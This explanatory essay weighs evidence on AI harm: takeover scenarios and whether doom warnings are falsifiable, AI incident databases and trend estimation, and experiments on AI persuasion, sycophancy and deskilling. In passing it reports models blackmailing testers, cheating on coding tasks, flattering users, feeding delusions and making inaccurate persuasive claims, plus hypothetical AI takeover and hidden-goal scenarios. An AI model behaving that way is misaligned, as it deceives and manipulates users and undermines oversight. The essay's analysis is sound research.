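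People seem to make this error because an invasion is a plausible cause of a break in relations. They naturally ask how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the high answer raises their estimate of both events happening together. In another of the experiments, people made a similar error even with $25 at stake. Betting on rolls of a die, 65% of the players chose a sequence of results that was certain to be less likely than one of the alternatives, because it looked more typical of the die.

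Yudkowsky knew about these results long before writing the book. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a 2007 post on the forum LessWrong, he asked readers how many details their favourite futurists attach to their predictions.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe the opposite error, in which people who judge probability by imagining scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. The flood estimates may therefore have been inconsistent partly because 2.2% was too low, since students who were not told about an earthquake had to think of causes themselves. The same bias could lead a reader to overrate a vivid story about AI and underrate a rise in harm that could happen in many ordinary ways.

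### What a scenario can do for a trend

If an outcome can come about by twenty different routes, each with a 2% chance, and no two can happen together, the outcome has a 40% chance even though every single route is very unlikely. If a critic then shows that one of the routes won't happen, the chance of the outcome falls only to about 39%, because the other nineteen routes account for 38 of the remaining 98 percentage points.

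This is why refuting Sable's path to power does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, and why showing that banks would catch a particular voice-cloning scheme reveals little about total fraud. But an objection to one scenario sometimes applies to all of them. If banks confirmed every large payment through a separate channel, they would defeat fake voices, video and emails alike. The twenty routes would then share a weak point, and the 40% could collapse at once. Judging an objection therefore requires knowing whether it concerns a detail of the plot or a condition on which the whole trend depends.

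The calculation also assumes that the twenty routes exist and that someone has estimated how likely each one is. Anyone can answer every objection with "there are other ways". Yudkowsky and Soares offer alternatives in their plot, but a list of bad endings without probabilities can't show that good endings are rare.

Refuting a vivid scenario does little to weaken the case for a trend, and the scenario itself does even less to support it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, or help to set bounds on its probability, but they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability. Kasirzadeh's story about 2040 is useful in this limited way because it shows how small harms could combine into a large one. Readers who conclude from it that the collapse is *likely* have probably made the same mistake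 as the forecasters in Istanbul.

Critics can misuse the conjunction rule too. They can split any warning into ten steps, give each a probability of 80%, and conclude that the danger is only 11%. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the outcome needs every step. The four premises of the amplification argument, at 80% each, would give about 41%, but harm could rise even if one of them, such as growing exposure, were false.

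### Is the warning unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, raise a more basic objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a murderous superintelligence already exists. They write that a theory of how AI training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent AIs.

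Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and good cookies fit both theories. Without specific evidence of a plot, we rightly ignore the possibility of poison. Barnett and colleagues think we should likewise ignore the possibility that friendly chatbots have hidden motives, unless there is specific evidence of them. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models that would be easy to make friendly, then declared that their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

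Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix. It lists models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or fed their delusions, and it includes the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They regard these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is recognisably human, including Grok's reference to Hitler, and that such behaviour is rare. S.K., a forum user who annotated the essay paragraph by paragraph, disagrees, citing a persona of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it online. S.K. adds that even purely human drives would be little comfort, given what the Nazis did.

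Collecting more odd incidents can't settle this dispute, because neither side defined "alien" before looking at them. Barnett and colleagues' argument is also inconsistent. They call the theory untestable, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs doing so. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. The theory can fairly be called unfalsifiable only if its defenders reject that prediction.

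S.K. argues that current models have nothing to gain from plotting a takeover, because none could survive without people or take over the world. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay generalise the point, arguing that some dangerous behaviour would appear only in very capable systems. They add that logical arguments are evidence too. They're right that nobody should dismiss an argument merely because it is theoretical. But its premises still need support, and the absence of plots doesn't provide any, because both sides expected it.

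Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable, which gives people time to notice problems and fix them. S.K. responds with AI 2027, a published scenario in which the developers don't notice that an intermediate model has the wrong aims, because they have no faithful record of its reasoning. As a scenario, it shows that gradual progress might give no warning, but not that this is likely.

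Others say the predictions exist and are coming true. Duncan Sabien, a defender of MIRI, wrote on the same forum that the group had talked for years about deception, hacking and "brittle proxies" (goals that match what developers want only under familiar conditions), and that current systems show them. The credit MIRI deserves depends on how specific its old statements were and whether other people expected the same things.

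A clever reply is that the charge applies equally to both sides. Suppose two people expect AI to become ever more capable, but one thinks it will then kill us and the other thinks it will make us rich. They predict the same events for the next few years, so those years can't refute one without refuting the other. MIRI's supporters add that their view was testable against the view that general AI was a century away, and that it has done well in that comparison.

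The logic is sound. When new evidence arrives, the odds between two views A and B change according to

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given A) / P(evidence given B).

If both views make the evidence equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. The fact that a view is untested is therefore no reason to adopt its rival. It is also no reason to be 99% sure of the original view, because that confidence would have to come entirely from arguments that no observation has checked. One critic drew a comparison with asteroids, arguing that someone who knows enough to be certain of an impact should be able to tell astronomers where to point their telescopes.

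No number of quiet years can refute the claim that a disaster will happen some day, whereas a single disaster would refute the claim that it never will. Defenders answer that each quiet year should still count a little against the first claim, but that is true only if the claim includes a hazard rate. A forecast of a 10% chance of disaster each year should lose credibility after five quiet years, because such a run had only a 59% chance under that forecast and would be certain if disaster never happens. Quiet years before superintelligence don't count against the claim that the danger begins with superintelligence, if the claim doesn't say when that will be.

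A more practical approach is to look for near-term questions on which the two sides disagree. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments). The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change a participant's view of the risk from AI. Suppose a participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and would raise it to 16% if some event happened by 2030 and lower it to 4% if it didn't. That event is worth tracking because the outcome would change the participant's estimate. A question that would leave the estimate at 10% either way isn't useful for this purpose, even if it sounds dramatic.

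### Which trend claims escape the charge?

Barnett and colleagues exempt some warnings. They find risks most plausible when they have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers can measure both in each new model. A claim that flattery will increase while companies keep training models for users' approval can therefore be proved wrong within a year or two, as long as the forecaster chooses the measure and the size of the increase beforehand. Claims about fraud can be tested in the same way, although the FBI's figures are poorly suited to this.

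The accumulative hypothesis is only partly testable. Researchers could check whether disinformation makes governments slower to respond to cyberattacks, because both already exist. They have no comparable way to check the claim that such damage will one day pass a threshold and cause a collapse.

A sudden takeover by an AI that had behaved well until then is the hardest case. It could happen without early signs, but a rising trend is not evidence that it will if people who expect a good outcome predict the same trend. Five more years of worsening AI flattery would be good evidence about flattery, but it would be evidence about extinction only if Yudkowsky and Soares had said in advance how much flattery their theory predicts and their critics had predicted less.

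## Does a rising count of AI incidents mean rising harm?

People who say that harm from AI is growing often cite the number of *AI incidents*, recorded cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that a US non-profit launched in 2020, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor shows a similar rise. It counted a record 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month.

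The AI Incident Database has grown faster in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a quarterly report by one of the database's editors, lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next roundup lists 108, and the one for May to July 2026 lists 148. By mid-November, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1,828, which means another 210 were added in about three and a half months.

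### How the two sources collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles, which editors check and group into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most of these contributors submit articles they come across by chance. A case therefore usually gets in only if a journalist covers it and one of a fairly small group of people notices the article. According to Stanford HAI, the database also leans towards English-language media and highly visible events.

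Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to search for. While looking into AI-generated videos about an election in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and about 15 of the 148 entries for May to July came from that search. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. The period an entry is listed under also doesn't show when the harm occurred. Only about a third of the first 122 entries in that batch are dated within those three months, and one concerns an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

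Stanford HAI notes that late additions like these also change the totals for past years. The most recent year is usually the least complete, so the rise from 2024 to 2025 may be larger than 55%. Counts can also fall because the archive lacks staff or submissions. The AI Incident Database's own analysts attribute its 2022 dip to limited data collection rather than to fewer incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of volunteers to find cases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each event as an incident, if harm has happened, or a hazard, if it plausibly could happen. The monitor held almost 19,000 incidents and hazards in November 2026. This method catches far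 more cases in far more languages than volunteers do, but it also picks up much that few people would call an incident, such as Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres, which was listed as a hazard.

The software also counts some events more than once, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained. For 2024, the same process reduced eight matches to one case. The OECD's technical page *Event Registry data* describes a different method for the period before November 2024, so earlier and later figures may not be comparable.

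Neither source weights incidents by size. In November 2026, a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software was one entry in the AI Incident Database, and so was a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count incidents as an unsolved problem, because there is no agreement on whether a failure that recurs, or one model's effects on many people, should count as one incident or many.

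### Reporting, exposure and harm per exposure

A count of incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

The first two give total harm, as in the amplification argument. The third covers everything that must happen for a harm to reach a database, including somebody realising that AI was involved.

A 55% rise in the count could come from very different changes in these quantities. If total harm stayed the same, a 55% rise in the share recorded would produce it. If the share recorded stayed the same and exposure doubled, harm per exposure must have fallen by about 22%, since 1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78. A doubling of exposure is plausible, since ChatGPT alone went from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million that December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected.

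The share of incidents that get recorded has probably risen as well. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article (Booth, 2026), Atherton attributes part of the increase to greater media scrutiny of AI. According to the OECD's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak reassurance, because that share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices while the number of people harmed kept growing.

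Booth reports that accounts of people using AI maliciously, mainly for scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. If media attention fully explained the rising count, one might expect every type of incident to rise together. But journalists also move from one topic to another. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gained share, some lost it and others came and went. From the news alone, it's hard to tell whether harm has changed or only editors' interests.

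Surveys don't depend on press coverage, but they still have the other problems. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked businesses about their own AI incidents, and 8% reported some in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The increase could mean worse systems, heavier use of the same systems, or better record-keeping.

### A method for separating them

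Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, where researchers also work with patchy reports from a population of unknown size. They start by defining a question with four parts, abbreviated as SORT: the *subject* (who or what is at risk), the *opportunity* (what exposes them to the harm), the *risk event* (the harm to be counted) and the *timeframe*. One of their questions is how many crashes involving injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in each calendar year. Fixing the wording in advance serves the same purpose as setting resolution criteria for a forecast.

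The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two consecutive periods. The evidence falls into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, gives the number directly.
2. No single source is complete, so the analyst combines partial ones.
3. There is too little data even for that, and experts give a plausible range.
4. The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, and the analyst abstains.

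Incident databases provide only a minimum here, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record. Confidence in the final result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

The analyst then compares growth rates. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per exposure is rising. Combining the direction of exposure with the direction of harm per exposure gives four trajectories, which have different implications for total harm:

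| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Rises |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Can rise or fall |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Can rise or fall |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Falls |

A question is *unclassifiable* if the data can't establish both directions.

In the last step, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A program repeatedly draws random values within these limits and classifies each draw. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat, which makes the draw unclassifiable. The program also moves weight from the four trajectories to "unclassifiable" when a quantity moves in different directions across draws.

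### Chatbots and conversations about self-harm

The main worked case concerns people who turn to a chatbot while thinking about suicide or self-harm. Several wrongful-death lawsuits in the US allege that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues ask how many of these conversations with US users in 2024 and in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

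The incident records are of little help. A language model that searched the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries about wider problems, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so these figures are hardly a reliable minimum.

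So Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the proportion of its users in the US. The result rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) they took the finding that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also published test results for successive models, from which they inferred how often responses fell short of what the company wanted: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Each week's estimate is then

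US weekly users × 0.15% × share of inadequate responses.

The annual number of relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew by two-thirds, while the share of these conversations with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. Using uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, their program gives 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

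The published weights are a cautious version of the probabilities the program calculates before its final adjustment, so they are not quite probabilities themselves. Before that adjustment, the same inputs give roughly an 82% chance that the rate fell by more than 5% and a 14% chance that it rose by more than 5%.

### How much the inputs can bear

The weakest input for total harm is the constant 0.15%. OpenAI published that figure once, in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every month from January 2024. Exposure therefore grows in proportion to the number of users, and the tripling reflects only that more people used chatbots, not any change in how likely users were to be in distress. If early users had been more troubled and the share in 2024 had been 0.30%, there would have been 4.8 million harmful responses that year, and total harm would have fallen in 2025. Any 2024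 share above 0.25% would reverse the trend. If the 2024 share had instead been half of OpenAI's figure, because people only later got used to confiding in chatbots, total harm would have more than tripled.

The estimated rate for 2024 is 60% regardless of the number of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of inadequate responses, so an error in exposure largely cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. Their program nonetheless draws harm and exposure independently, which probably overstates the uncertainty that exposure adds to the rate. The rate depends on the 60%, 20% and 8% figures.

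Those percentages come from tests on difficult conversations, which OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The share in ordinary use may be far lower, in which case the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are far too high. If the share were a tenth as high in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, though the proportional change between them would be the same. OpenAI's definition is also broader than the question, since a response can fall short of what the company wants without encouraging or tolerating self-harm.

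The evidence for the *direction* of the rate is better. OpenAI estimates that inadequate responses in live use fell by 65% as it introduced an improved model and additional safeguards. Clinicians who graded difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Agreement between clinicians ranged from 71% to 77% across OpenAI's mental-health tests, but only a large error in one direction would turn such a fall into a rise.

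All of this evidence, however, comes from OpenAI and covers only its own products. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT matters more in the second year. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. Most of the high-profile deaths involve teenagers, but the estimate treats all conversations the same regardless of the user's age. The rate seems likely to be falling for ChatGPT, but a fall across all chatbots is an assumption.

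The yearly totals also hide a fall in harm in the second half of 2025. The same inputs imply that chatbots gave about 31,000 harmful responses a week in January 2024 and, assuming linear growth in users, about 150,000 a week by July 2025. By December 2025 the figure was back down to about 29,000, even with seven times as many users as in January 2024, yet the estimated total for 2025 was two-thirds higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. Extrapolating from the yearly totals of 2.4 million and 4 million would predict more harm in 2026, but the December rate, with no further growth in users, implies about 1.5 million harmful responses for the year.

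The estimate also doesn't measure the harm that people worry about, because it counts responses rather than injuries or deaths. It leaves out how many people a chatbot persuaded to seek help. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis would have to subtract any harm that AI prevents.

### Where classification works and where it fails

Better records make the trend easier to measure for self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the reports that match the question rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from announcements by one company, Waymo, but the crash counts come from required reports rather than newspaper stories.

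Deliberate attacks are much harder to assess. Mengesha and colleagues examined whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. The telecoms company Verizon, which compiles breach data from many contributors, recorded 117 breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms is probably noise, because the size of the firm was unknown in most cases and the contributors change from year to year. No source separates attacks that used AI from other attacks. The number of attempted attacks, which would measure exposure, is also missing because large firms tend to deal with failed attacks internally.

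Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that exposure to deepfake investment scams is growing faster than harm, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams. They rightly leave the case unclassified, because this guess depends on two growth rates that they can't measure. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and various security companies report steep increases in deepfake attempts. But the FBI didn't count references to AI separately before 2025, and nobody records how many Americans see a fake celebrity endorsement and ignore it. The AI Incident Database is too imprecise to fill these gaps, since its 21 matching entries for 2025 might represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims.

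"Unclassifiable" doesn't mean that harm is stable. In both cases Mengesha and colleagues believe that attacks are increasing.

### What each measure is good for

A health minister deciding how many crisis counsellors to pay for needs to know total harm, regardless of whether more people are in danger because chatbots got worse or because more people use them. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI's new safeguards worked needs to know harm per exposure, because total harm could rise even after an effective safety update if enough new users arrived.

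Growing exposure and rising harm per exposure can also call for different remedies. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that limits on deployment or access, such as an age limit on companion apps, may work best where growing exposure drives the harm. Where harm per exposure is rising, the remedy has to address whatever makes each use more dangerous.

A harm's trajectory label shouldn't decide its priority by itself. A "mitigating" harm that affects a million people may deserve more attention than an "escalating" one that affects fifty. The overall rate could also fall while the risk to teenagers rose, if adults moved to safer chatbots and teenagers to less safe ones. That is a reason to assess the trend separately for each group.

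### Harms that rarely become incidents

A harm enters a public database only if someone can detect it and recognise AI as a cause, a record exists and reaches a person who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the case fits the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe six such stages. If half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016).

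A chatbot that insults a customer on a well-known company's website will easily be recorded as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this kind of case with an imaginary credit-scoring system that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can prove what happened or afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

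Some harms have no incident to report. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites students who learn less because they rely too much on AI and people whose relationships suffer because of AI companions. Neither harm usually happens on a particular day. Li and colleagues called this difficulty trajectory neglect, and it affects the companies as well as the press. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to detect diffuse effects themselves and then depend entirely on reports from the people affected, who may not have noticed anything either.

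Incident counts are therefore least informative about dependence, flattery and loss of skill, which are central to the argument that AI amplifies human weaknesses. Recorded cases of dependence might rise because journalists learned what to look for from a few lawsuits. The count could also stay flat while the harm spread among people who never make the news. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies for harms this private or this common. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask the same questions every year, and companies would have to keep their definitions fixed. OpenAI already warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with its past ones.

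## What do experiments show about AI and human judgement?

Experiments can test whether AI makes people lonelier or less skilled, while surveys may show only that people who use AI a lot are lonelier or less skilled than others. Researchers randomly assign people to different AI systems, so the groups should otherwise be alike. If the groups end up differing by more than chance would plausibly explain, the AI is probably the cause. Researchers have tested four of the ways AI might act on human weaknesses: persuasion, flattery, reliance and emotional attachment. Many of these experiments take less than an hour, though a few follow people for weeks or months.

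### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

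The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is a little surprising because many warnings about AI persuasion assume that it will find each person's private vulnerabilities. People seem to have a more ordinary weakness, which is that they readily believe someone who has a lot to say.

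Persuasive models were also less accurate. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, classed 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may instead arise because a model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes runs out of true ones.

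In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000.

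The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A fraudster who hires people to type messages would therefore gain a lot from switching to AI, although none of these experiments involved fraud.

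In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. This is better evidence than a change on an opinion scale because people gave up real money, though very little of it.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure votes, and they doubt that many people would keep up such a 14-minute conversation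 outside a paid survey.

Persuasion can also help people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which people adopted them. In their own experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Whether AI persuasion leaves people better or worse informed therefore depends largely on the people who build and instruct the models.

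### Flattery

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with or praises its users too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

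The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it for eight turns with an AI that was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, found that this willingness fell by more, 28% and 21%. The effect may be smaller for real conflicts because people already have firm views about them.

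In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants trusted a reply less if a label led them to believe that an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

The experiment's main weakness is that both groups talked to an AI with an opinion, so it can't separate the effect of praise from that of criticism. The results would look the same if the critical AI made people more willing to apologise and the flattering one changed nothing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions right after one conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

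*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap by including a neutral AI. A second model removed any approving language from the neutral AI's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who talked to a flattering AI about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Blame isn't the same as unwillingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that some of that result came from the critical AI.

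The same researchers ran one of the few experiments on flattery that lasted longer than a single conversation. Over three weeks, 1,364 US adults either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI to talk to. By the end, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They were also about 0.4 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice.

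Both differences are small. Researchers often express a difference between two groups as *Cohen's d*:

d = difference between the group averages ÷ typical spread within the groups.

Here *d* was about 0.2 for each. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery made no difference. People with the flattering AI did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own opinions. The researchers chose topics that involved questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because flattery is most likely to matter there, so the effects might be smaller in everyday conversations.

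Another of these experiments gives some support to Harris's argument that corrective AI sells badly. After 500 people had tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but not that its advice was more useful. But 45% preferred one of the other two, a large enough share of the market for a company to serve.

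### Reliance and loss of skill

People may fail to learn a skill because AI does the work for them, or they may lose a skill they already had. Experiments mostly test learning, because it happens fast enough to measure in a single session.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning. The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout, and skipped nearly twice as many.

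Part of this gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying the AI's answers. This removed about 26% of the people who worked alone and 3% of those with AI. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers instead selected participants using a test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipped problems was small enough to be chance.

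How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use it. Those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start, although they had done about as well on the earlier test.

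The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the gap was still there the next day. The results also don't show that anyone lost a skill. People who worked alone had practised on 11 or 12 problems by the time of the test, while many of the others had practised on very few, so the difference in practice could explain the gap.

Other studies of learning have mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI and then did worse without it than students who had never used it. An AI tutor designed to guide students instead of answering for them largely prevented this harm. The review also cites work that found immediate benefits from AI and no later loss of skill, and concludes that the evidence does not establish lasting harm. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper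 on AI and loss of skill, describes a small experiment (52 participants) in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

People may also misjudge what they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did alone. A teacher or manager who sees only the assisted work would overestimate their skill.

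Evidence that experts lose existing skills after using AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced it or in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

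The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, mentions the season and the mix of patients as possible differences. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics pointed out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. The average number of adenomas per examination also didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at spotting them.

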